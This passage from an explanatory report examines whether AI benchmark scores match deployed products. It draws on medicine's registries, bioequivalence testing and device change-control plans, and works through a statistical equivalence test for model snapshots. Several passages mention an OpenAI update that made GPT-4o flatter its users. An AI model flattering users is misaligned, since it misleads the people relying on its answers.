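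Anthropic had more trouble in spring 2026, this time with its coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

| In force | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | Faster answers, but users found the product less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that discarded all but the latest reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
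| 16 to 20 April | A system-prompt instruction to keep messages between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The bug removed Claude's record of why it had made its earlier choices, roughly as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had done with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had told users about the lower default effort in a message in the product, but most kept the new setting.

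None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so rerunning a launch benchmark through it would have given the same result throughout, even while Claude Code users were complaining. A test inside Claude Code might also have missed the bug, since benchmarks rarely leave a session idle for an hour. Anthropic's internal evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, and several weeks of testing before the new prompt's release had shown no decline. The 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time.

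Small declines are hard to detect even with the right test. Larch's score varies by about three points from run to run, so a three-point drop between two single runs could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a drop that size with an ordinary significance test would take about 16 runs of the benchmark on each version.

On 12 September 2026, nine days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's product lead for Codex listed several faults that the company had fixed, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人* (2026, in Chinese). Some badly configured servers had measurably reduced quality for the small share of traffic they handled. An optional experiment in managing the conversation record, which could make Astra stop early or reply to old messages, had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Instructions written for earlier models had also activated too often and could keep Astra from checking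 its work. Even if the launch scores were all correct, they could have described a better system than the one these users had.

### Why providers keep changing their models

Providers have good reasons to keep changing a product after they test it. OpenAI's freedom to change GPT-4o let it release a flattering version, but also let it withdraw that version within days. A rule requiring new benchmarks before every change would have delayed the withdrawal. By OpenAI's count, it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. *Auditing a Moving Target* points out that providers compete on both capability and cost, which gives them constant reasons to retrain, redirect and retire models.

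A provider might be tempted to save money by making a model slightly worse. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed the 2025 decline on bugs alone, in a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company's detailed account makes this believable, but outsiders can't check it.

Aliases also save customers work. DeepSeek said that it kept the name deepseek-chat so that software written for the old model would continue to run on the new one. A small company with a simple chatbot may prefer to get improvements automatically rather than test each release itself. A hospital that has spent months checking a model's answers would probably prefer no changes, and can choose a provider that offers pinned snapshots. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends that such customers keep their own tests and automatically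 block any update that fails them.

Pinning a model to a dated snapshot fixes the weights but not necessarily the filters, routing or servers around them, and providers eventually retire old snapshots. Pinning is also mainly an option for people who write software. Someone who types questions into a chatbot gets whatever the provider is running that day.

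## How medicine fought selective reporting, and how well it worked

Readers of a launch announcement can't see the benchmarks or model variants that the developer left out. Doctors have had the same difficulty with drug trials, and medical researchers have spent more than twenty years measuring the problem and trying to fix it. Public registries now let outsiders catch many cases of selective reporting, but they haven't stopped it.

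A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as patients' mood, sleep and side effects. Before it starts, the researchers should name a primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment. Otherwise, they could pick one that improved by chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. About half of these false alarms will favour the drug, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better on any one outcome. If a trial measures 27 independent outcomes, the chance that the drug looks significantly better on at least one of them is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers the figure, but researchers who choose their primary outcome after seeing the results still have a good chance of finding one that favours a useless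 drug.

### What the journals left out

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, by Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), compared the published articles for 102 randomised trials with the trials' protocols. Researchers had filed these protocols with two Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995, and journal readers did not have access to them. The median number of outcomes per trial was 27.

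In 82 of the trials, the protocol or the article named a primary outcome. In 51 of those (62%), the primary outcomes in the two documents differed, sometimes in several ways. In 26 trials, the article reported a planned primary outcome as non-primary, and in 20 it left one out. In 12, it reported a non-primary outcome as primary, and in 11 it added a primary outcome that wasn't in the protocol. None of the articles mentioned a change. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who replied said no, although their documents showed that they had.

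The changes behind the 62% figure favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest, so the figure is not a rate of cheating. There is stronger evidence of bias in how fully the articles reported each outcome. For measures of whether a treatment worked, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which articles fully report 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. They could calculate the odds for only 50 trials, and the size of the bias varied widely among those trials.

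*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) found a much clearer pattern. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify its methods in advance and hand over the raw data. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched the journals for each trial.

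| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, but the FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the planned primary outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a favourable one.

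In *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, Chan (2008) separates the decision to publish a trial from the decision about which of its results to report. The antidepressant figures give a rough idea of how much each inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit over placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients' scores vary. The average was 0.31 across all the trials the FDA had seen, 0.37 across the published trials using the FDA's numbers, and 0.41 across the published trials using the journals' numbers. Unpublished trials account for about 0.06 of the inflation and altered reporting for about 0.04. The unpublished trials are comparable to the variants a developer discards in best-of-N selection.

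The drugs still beat the placebo when all the evidence was counted, but they looked about a third more effective in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

### Study 329

The best-known case of outcome switching is Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. The trial compared paroxetine and an older drug, imipramine, with a placebo in 275 participants. Martin Keller and colleagues' 2001 article gave the impression that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

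Critics who later compared the article with the company's documents disagreed. According to MDedge, they found that Keller and colleagues had introduced new outcome measures, conflated primary and secondary outcomes, and played down a primary outcome on which the drug made no significant difference. Keller's team had also reversed its position on whether suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric problems were related to the drug. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, adds that a medical communications company produced all the drafts. SmithKline Beecham then sent the published article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for unapproved uses.

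The new outcome measures would have been hard to spot without the original plan. Much of the evidence came out through the courts. New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial and concluded that neither drug had worked and that both had increased harms. They could read the original case report forms for 34% of the participants, and there they found side effects that they thought the company had miscategorised, such as events labelled "mood lability" that they considered suicidality.

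The correction took 14 years, a lawsuit and access to company files. If the planned outcomes had been public, anyone could have begun the correction in 2001 by comparing them with the article.

### Registries, deadlines, checklists and early review

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, opened in 2000, but researchers had little reason to register every trial. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors gave them a reason in 2005, when its member journals began considering trials for publication only if researchers had registered them by the time the first patient enrolled. Thousands of other journals now claim to follow the rule, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023).

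The journals' rule could do little about trials that nobody tried to publish. The US Congress addressed those in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, whose current requirements took effect in April 2017. According to *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023), the sponsor or lead researcher of a covered trial must register it within 21 days of its start and post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of collecting the last data on a primary outcome. The law sets fines of more than $10,000 a day for missing results. It doesn't require a full statistical analysis plan, so researchers have some freedom in their analysis even when they keep to the registered outcome.

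CONSORT is a guideline for writing articles about randomised trials, first published in 1996 and most recently revised in 2025. Under the 2010 version, authors should completely define their planned primary and secondary outcomes. They can still change outcomes after the trial begins, but should report any change and give the reasons.

Registered reports go further by moving the journal's decision earlier. Ordinarily, reviewers see a study after it is finished, when an exciting result may sway them. In a registered report, they judge the question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. A second, lighter review after the study checks whether the researchers followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* traces the format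 to Chris Chambers, who introduced it at the journal *Cortex*.

Registered reports remove much of the motive for switching outcomes, since a disappointing result no longer prevents publication. Researchers may still explore their data, but they must label unplanned analyses as exploratory. The chapter was written by enthusiasts who have published registered reports themselves, and they acknowledge that many editors have resisted the format because it means extra work and might bring them less interesting papers. The format has spread mainly in psychology. Unlike a trial registry, the journal may keep the original plan private, so outsiders depend on its reviewers to compare the plan with the result.

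### How often the primary outcome still changes

The TARG group combined 70 studies that had compared registrations or protocols with publications. Together these covered 6,314 pieces of research, nearly all clinical. The group estimated that between 29% and 37% of them contained at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the 70 studies didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the estimate includes some changes that were disclosed.

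For *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues drew a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Of these, 69 (53%) had been registered in advance. In an older analysis, the figure was 21% for trials published between 2005 and 2017, so registration has become much more common. But 24 of the 69 registered trials had a substantive discrepancy in a primary outcome, and in another eight the article or the registry entry was too vague to compare. That leaves 37 trials, or 28% of the whole sample, that were registered in advance and reported as planned. Only one person extracted the data, and the findings come from a conference abstract, but a few misjudged trials wouldn't change the overall result.

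In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) examined German trials completed between 2009 and 2017, checking earlier versions of each registry entry as well as the latest one. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* covers trials from the pandemic.

| Study | Trials compared | Share with a changed primary outcome | What counted as a change |
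|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 82 | 62% | Major discrepancies between protocol and article |
| TARG group | 6,314 studies | 29–37% | Whatever each of 70 earlier studies had counted |
| Holst and colleagues | 292 | 55% (23% major) | Any change after the start, including extra or missing detail |
| COVID-19 trials | 212 | 49% | Differences between registry and report, including in timing |
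| Cristea and colleagues | 69 | 35% | Substantive differences between registry and article |

The table doesn't show a trend. Chan and colleagues used protocols, which contain more detail than registry entries and so give a checker more to find. Holst and colleagues, for example, counted a change from measuring seizures after 24 hours to measuring them after 48 hours as minor. Rates also differ greatly between groups of trials. The TARG group calculated that another study like those it reviewed could plausibly find changes in anywhere from 10% to 68% of trials. But every study in the table found changes in at least a substantial minority of trials, including the one that looked only at trials published 19 years after the journals' rule came in.

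### Somebody has to compare the record with the article

A registry entry can't prevent outcome switching if nobody reads it. Holst and colleagues cite a survey in which only a minority of peer reviewers had checked the registry entry for the trial they were reviewing. Readers have even less reason to check, since they usually assume the journal has done it.

In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked whether trials reported the outcomes they had planned to report. They examined every trial published over six weeks in five leading journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Whenever the outcomes didn't match, they sent the journal a letter for publication, 58 in all. All five journals officially endorsed CONSORT, but according to *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, some were reluctant to print the letters, and COMPare found "extensive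 misunderstandings among journal editors about correct outcome reporting". Of the 89 studies in the TARG group's review, COMPare was the only one that had tried to correct the discrepancies it found.

Some of the resistance was reasonable. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, argued that checkers should compare an article with the full protocol instead of the registry entry. Protocols are more thorough, and researchers are more likely to update them when plans change. But as the TARG group points out, a protocol often becomes public only when the article does. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers updated it before or after they saw the results.

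Giving reviewers the information may not be enough either. In a later experiment at medical journals, C. W. Jones and colleagues sent peer reviewers each study's registration details and found no effect on discrepancies. This isn't very surprising, since reviewers are unpaid and have many other things to check. The TARG group has tried assigning one reviewer to look for discrepancies, but only in a small feasibility study.

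### Changes inside the registry

Researchers can edit an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov at any time, which is useful when a trial adds a hospital or recruits more slowly than expected. But the latest version of an entry may not contain the original plan. Suppose researchers register heart attacks as their primary outcome, find no difference, and change the entry to blood pressure before they publish. A reviewer who compares the article with the current entry will see the same primary outcome in both.

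The registry keeps the old versions, and Holst and colleagues used software to retrieve them. In 41 of the 292 trials they examined in detail (14%), the article matched the latest entry but the primary outcome had changed earlier in the entry's history. In 13 of the 292 (4%), such a change was major, meaning the trial's researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one.

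The timing of some changes is also suspicious. Of the 1,746 trials in the study, 49 had a major change between the end of the trial and its publication, when the researchers could have known the results. Another 36 had a major change after publication, which can make the registry match the published article.

Holst and colleagues had no data on whether the changes favoured significant results, and an edit doesn't show why it was made. Registry entries changed in 47% of company-sponsored trials and 14% of the others. Companies may have adjusted their outcomes more often, or they may have kept their entries up to date while university researchers neglected theirs. Changes can also be hard to judge. Two reviewers who independently compared articles with registry entries reached only moderate agreement.

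### Whether registration makes results more believable

Decker and Ottaviani looked for signs of selective reporting in 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. A p-value is the probability that a useless drug would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If researchers report everything they find, p-values just below 0.05 should be about as common as those just above it. If those just below are much more common, this suggests that some researchers reworked their analysis until the result was significant, or withheld results that weren't.

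Among trials registered after they had started, results were about 54% more common just past the threshold for statistical significance than just short of it. Trials registered on time showed no statistically significant jump at the threshold. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, which makes sense because a trial's success seldom depends on them.

This is good evidence that a trial registered on time is more believable, but weaker evidence that registration made it so. Careful researchers may both register on time and report honestly, and the trials registered on time were also more likely to have an independent committee monitoring the data. Decker and Ottaviani adjusted for such differences and also compared trials with the same sponsor. They describe the result as robust, but it looks less so in the tables in Ottaviani's later slides, *Some Economics of Clinical Trials* (2024).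 Among trials with the same sponsor, the share of significant results is about 10 percentage points higher for those registered late in one range around the threshold, but almost no higher in a range half as wide.

The slides also give early results from a study of how researchers edit their entries. Decker, Ottaviani and Marta Maxia trained a language model to identify trials with major changes to their registered primary outcome. Among trials registered on time, the suspicious jump appeared only in those with major changes. If this result holds, a registry entry is a sign of credibility mainly when the researchers have not changed the primary outcome. But the work was unfinished, and the software misclassified about a fifth of the trials in tests. The p-value for the jump was 0.049, just below the usual threshold.

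Another way to judge the reforms is to compare trials from before and after them. In an update to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials with negative results, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. The journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' average benefit, but by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

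Reporting did improve for these drugs, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration was the cause. The newer trials were about three times as large, and large trials are harder for a company to leave unpublished. Companies had also faced lawsuits and public criticism over hidden results between the two periods. With only four newer drugs, one company's habits can greatly affect the overall result. For example, all five negative trials of vilazodone went unpublished.

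The update's list of trials provides some further evidence that registration helped. Journals accurately reported six of the eight negative trials listed with a public registry number, but only one of the seven listed without one. However, five of those seven are the vilazodone trials, so the difference may be due more to that drug's history than to registration.

Other studies have found mixed results. Decker and Ottaviani cite one that found the journals' registration rule had no effect on publication bias, and another that found registration reduced the advantage of sponsors' drugs in psychiatric trials. In economics, registration alone made no difference to suspicious patterns in p-values, but studies with a complete analysis plan had fewer of them. A registry entry that names an outcome without explaining how it will be analysed may leave researchers too much freedom in choosing the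 analysis.

### Duties that nobody enforces

Many researchers ignore the duty to post results. Of the 50,730 completed or terminated drug trials that Decker and Ottaviani considered, only 43.5% had reported any results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The others didn't necessarily break the law, since the sample probably includes trials that it doesn't cover. But the FDA has done little to enforce the law. It issued its first notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, and by April 2023 it had issued four notices and collected no fines.

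Journals have also been lax about enforcing their own rules. In the 2024 sample, Cristea and colleagues found 24 trials that had not been registered in advance but were published in journals whose instructions required it, either directly or by reference to international standards. Among trials registered late, the median delay was 632 days, long enough for many trials to have produced results. Authors also rarely follow CONSORT's request to declare changes. In the German sample, 161 trials had changed a primary outcome at some point, but only two of the articles mentioned it. Among the COVID-19 trials, 16 of the 104 reports with a switched outcome gave a justification.

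The antidepressant companies disclosed more when they needed approval to sell their drugs. They gave the FDA the negative trials that never reached the journals, along with the raw data and the results on the planned outcomes, and the FDA's statisticians reran the analyses. The FDA therefore had a fairly complete picture of these drugs, while the evidence available to doctors made them look better than they were. A public registry gives outsiders some of the same information, but companies don't have to satisfy those outsiders before selling a product.

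### When changing the outcome is legitimate

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to abandon their original plan. Chan and colleagues note that a practical obstacle may make the planned outcome impossible to measure, or new evidence may show that it is unreliable. Forcing researchers to keep a bad measure would waste the patients' participation. AI developers can face the same problem when a benchmark they planned to use turns out to contain many errors, as FrontierMath did.

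The HALT-IT trial tested a drug for acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. Its researchers first chose death from any cause as the primary outcome, then replaced it with death from bleeding within five days. The new outcome is more closely tied to what the drug does, since a treatment for bleeding can't be expected to prevent deaths from cancer. They published the change and their reasons in their analysis plan, *Tranexamic acid for acute gastrointestinal bleeding (the HALT-IT trial)*, before recruitment ended. They did not yet know which patients had received the drug, so they couldn't have picked the new outcome to get a better result.

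In a British trial of a programme against childhood obesity, the researchers registered the proportion of overweight or obese children as a primary outcome. Before taking any measurements, they switched to the children's average body mass index, adjusted for age and sex, because it could detect smaller differences. They failed to update the registry, so anyone who only compared the registry with the article would have counted this as outcome switching. But *Effectiveness of a childhood obesity prevention programme delivered through schools* explains the change and lists the other departures from the registered plan.

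An honest researcher can declare a change in a few sentences, so having a good reason for the change is a weak argument for leaving it undisclosed. The date of the change matters as much as the reason, because a sensible reason is easy to find once the results are known. Registries and published protocols can show the date if they keep old versions.

Disclosing a late change helps readers know what to question, but it doesn't make the change harmless. *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration*, a report on a breast cancer trial, discloses that the researchers registered the trial more than three months after enrolling the first participant. They had planned to analyse everyone they assigned to a group. Instead, they excluded four participants whose cancer had spread and analysed only the 487 of the remaining 601 who had completed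 at least one later assessment of the main outcome. People who feel worse may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire, so leaving out the other 114 could have changed the result.

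## Rules that tie the tested product to the product on sale

Swapping the model is a different problem from outcome switching, which is closer to choosing flattering benchmarks after seeing the scores. In Study 329, the company changed the measures of success, but the drug in the trial was still paroxetine. With Llama 4 Maverick, Meta tested one version of the model on LMArena and released another. Meta could have registered LMArena, the date and the scoring rule in advance and followed that entry exactly while still releasing a different model.

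Medicine has separate rules for changes to the product, covering generic copies, new manufacturing methods and updates to medical software. Regulators didn't write these rules for chatbots and haven't proposed applying them to benchmark scores, so the comparison is an analogy.

### Showing that two versions of a drug are equivalent

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States generally has to show that its version is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient at about the same rate and to the same extent. It usually doesn't repeat the trials that showed the original works. Companies can also test whether two versions of their own product are bioequivalent. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft finalized in May 2026, gives the example of comparing the formulation used in clinical trials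 with the one the company plans to sell, which is close to checking whether the benchmarked AI model is the released one.

The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), guidance for makers of generics, describes the usual study. Healthy volunteers take both products in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose and calculate the peak concentration and total exposure. For each measure, they divide the average for the new product by the average for the reference product. The products pass if the 90% confidence interval for this ratio lies entirely between 80.00% and 125.00%. The limits are symmetrical as ratios, because if one product delivers 80% as much as another, the second delivers 125% as much as the first.

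Suppose two studies each estimate that a generic delivers 110% as much of a drug as the original. The generic passes in the larger study, whose interval runs from 98% to 123%, but fails in the smaller one, whose interval runs from 94% to 129%. In an ordinary significance test, a small, noisy study helps a company that wants to find no difference, but an equivalence test requires the company to collect enough data to rule out a large difference in either direction. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each limit, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a product that is exactly at its limit.

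The FDA describes the usual limits as a clinical judgement. It recommends a different analysis that adjusts the limits for drugs such as some blood thinners, where a small change in dose can cause serious harm.

Some rules for bioequivalence studies would also be useful for benchmarks. Companies must submit every bioequivalence study they ran on the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures, so they can't submit only the best of several attempts. They should report the lot numbers of the products they tested, and they must keep samples for five years. Similarly, a model developer could name the exact snapshot behind each score and preserve its weights.

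Companies that change an approved generic drug usually start by comparing how the old and new versions dissolve in the laboratory. If the change calls for a human study, the FDA recommends comparing the new version with the reference product, usually the original drug, rather than with the generic's previous version. This stops small differences from adding up. Suppose a model developer allows a loss of up to three points between consecutive snapshots, and each update loses two. After five updates, the model would be ten points worse without having broken the rule. Comparing each update with the original snapshot would show a four-point loss at the second update, which is over the limit.

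### Changing how a biological drug is made

Manufacturers grow biological drugs, such as antibodies, in living cells. A new factory or a different cell culture can slightly alter these large molecules, and laboratory tests may miss some of the changes. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a common approach in ICH's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2004), known as Q5E. Under Q5E, the manufacturer compares the product before and after a manufacturing change and collects evidence that the change won't harm its quality, safety or effectiveness (EMA, *ICH Q5E Biotechnological/biological products subject to changes in their manufacturing process*).

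The two products have to be very similar, though they don't have to be identical, and the manufacturer has to know enough about the drug to judge that the remaining differences won't matter to patients. If laboratory comparisons leave doubt, the manufacturer may need new studies in animals or people.

The closest equivalent for a language model is a change made without retraining, such as storing the weights at lower precision or moving them to new servers. A provider could first check how often the two versions give the same answers, and rerun the full benchmarks only if the answers differ more than expected. But this works only if the provider checks the right things. Anthropic's tests at first missed the drop in quality caused by telling Claude Code to keep its messages short.

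### Approving a device's updates in advance

US rules for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that reads scans, come closest to addressing the problem of changing models. A manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves with retraining. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to get a set of future changes authorised along with the device, under what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan.

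The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria for success set in advance.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, both individually and together.

The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

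Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and plans to retrain it every year on new images. It tests each new version on images it kept out of the training data, and compares the results with those of the original version and the latest one. If the new version misses the criteria set in the plan, the company must record the failure and leave the update out. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a broken test computer. This restriction matters because a bad update with a 5% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time.

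The FDA also recommends that the label disclose the plan and, after a change, describe what the manufacturer changed, the data it used and how well the device now performs. If a device's label must carry a unique identifier, each new version needs a new identifier. A chatbot provider that followed these rules would have to disclose each update.

The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists similar labelling and enforcement rules in its summary of the August version.

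The plans suit narrow products better than general ones. The FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The X-ray company can define success as finding more fractures without raising more false alarms. The developer of a chatbot that people use for tax questions, poetry and programming would struggle to list everything the next snapshot might do differently. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so a chatbot developer would also have to test changes together, as the FDA recommends for devices.

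### Labels for computers that aren't on sale yet

Computer makers also publish benchmark results for machines they haven't started selling. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It separates "available" systems, which customers can already buy or rent, from "preview" systems, which are due soon, and from research, development and internal systems. In 2022, Nvidia entered its new H100 chip as a preview, which then meant it would be available within six months, according to HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022). The H100 was up to 4.5 times as fast as systems with Nvidia's older A100, but buyers could tell from the label that they would have to wait for it.

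Under MLPerf's submission rules as they stood in 2025, a company that entered a preview system committed to entering it again later as an available one. The preview result became invalid if the company failed to do so, or if the system on sale was slower by more than normal variation. The preview category is optional. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that all 12 processors in one 2025 round of training tests were already available.

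MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also cover advertising. A company that compares two results must clearly identify any difference in category, benchmark version, number of chips and several other settings. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the company would have had to disclose that Astra and its rivals used different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3.

MLPerf's categories are for computer systems, but the earlier examples of language models fit them quite well:

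| MLPerf category | Closest example among language models |
|---|---|
| Available | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with settings that any API customer can use |
| Preview | OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, about four months before release |
| Research, development or internal | The experimental Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena |

A rule like MLPerf's would have invalidated o3's December scores in April 2025, when the released model scored far lower. ARC Prize took the milder step of putting a note on its December post.

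The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which runs widely used processor benchmarks, has a simpler rule. The hardware and software behind a published result generally have to be on sale to ordinary customers within about three months. OpenAI's o3 would have missed that deadline by a few weeks. But a deadline alone would be too weak for language models, because a developer could meet it by releasing a different snapshot under the promised name. The rule would also have to require, as MLPerf's does, that the product on sale perform as well as the one tested.

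### An equivalence test for two snapshots

To apply such a rule, somebody has to decide whether two scores are close enough. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, publishes a score of 72% for one snapshot and releases a slightly later one. An outside tester gives the released snapshot a different set of equally difficult questions, and it scores 70%. Each set has 1,000 questions. Before the test, the developer and the tester agreed on an equivalence margin of three percentage points, meaning they would treat any smaller difference as unimportant.

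The observed difference is two points, and its standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or about 2.0 points.

The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −1.3 to 5.3 points. Zero is well inside the interval, so the developer might announce that the tester found no significant difference between the two snapshots. But the interval also extends well past three points, so the released snapshot could be five points worse. The test hasn't shown that the snapshots are equivalent or that they differ.

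This test was too small for any pair of snapshots with scores in this range to pass. Even if both had scored exactly 71%, the interval would have run from −3.3 to 3.3 points, which extends beyond the margin. With an observed difference of two points, the tester would need about 11,000 questions per snapshot to show equivalence.

A much cheaper solution is to give both snapshots the same 1,000 questions. In a bioequivalence study, each volunteer takes both products for a similar reason, since differences between people then largely cancel out. When both snapshots answer the same questions, neither can get an easier set by luck, and the questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. The uncertainty comes from the questions that only one of them gets right. If the tested snapshot alone gets *b* questions right, the released one alone gets *c* right, and there are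 *n* questions in all, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

If the scores are still 72% and 70%, the result depends on how often the snapshots disagree:

| Questions that only one snapshot gets right | 90% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within three points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412, as expected if their results are unrelated | −1.3 to 5.3 | No | Not shown |
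| 200 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No | Not shown |
| 80 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes | Not shown |
| 30 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

The interval is much narrower if the snapshots are closely related, as two versions of one model usually are. In the last row, the released snapshot is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. A customer who thinks a two-point loss matters should object to the margin, preferably before the test. Two equally good snapshots would usually pass. If they disagreed on 80 questions and each was right on 40 of them, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 1.5 points.

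These calculations use a simple approximation. The FDA warns in its draft that statisticians don't always agree on the best way to test equivalence for yes-or-no outcomes, such as right and wrong answers. A different method could change the conclusion in the last row, where the interval only just fits inside the margin.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Drug formulations can stay the same for years, but language models often change within weeks. Urgent fixes, such as withdrawing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, can't wait for approval.

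But testing a released model is much cheaper than running a drug trial, and it doesn't require volunteers to take a drug. Even the most expensive of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs cost only about $50,000. AI developers could therefore release an urgent fix first and test it for equivalence within days, which would be reckless with a new drug formulation. To make the comparison, the tester needs either access to the old snapshot or a record of its answers to the same questions.

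A more serious difference is that bioequivalence relies on the two products containing the same active ingredient. If the same amount reaches the blood at the same rate, doctors have good reason to expect the same effects, including effects that nobody measured in the study. Equal benchmark scores don't support that inference, because two snapshots can both score 70% on science questions while one flatters its users, as the GPT-4o update did, or writes insecure code.

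Even with drugs, equal averages can hide differences between people. The FDA's draft describes products that are equivalent for most people but not for a small group. Benchmark scores can hide more, as in the row with 80 disagreements. The overall score fell by only two points, but the released snapshot missed 50 questions that the tested one got right, and got 30 right that the tested one missed. If most of those 50 questions were about tax law, the released snapshot would be much worse for an accountant.

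Testing more abilities would help, but it would also produce more false alarms. The FDA recommends that a bioequivalence study have at least an 80% chance of passing products that are equivalent. If a snapshot had to pass ten independent tests with that chance on each, an equally good one would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. The tests would need many more questions, or the developer would have to decide in advance which abilities matter most.

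The two-sided limits also suit drugs better than models. Too much of a drug in the blood can be as dangerous as too little, but most customers would be happy with a higher score, so they need only the half of the test that rules out a large decline. Larch's released snapshot would fail that half too when the two snapshots answered separate questions, because it could be 5.3 points worse. The other half matters more for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, because an unexpected improvement could mean that the model needs stronger safeguards.

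## Disclosure standards and legal duties

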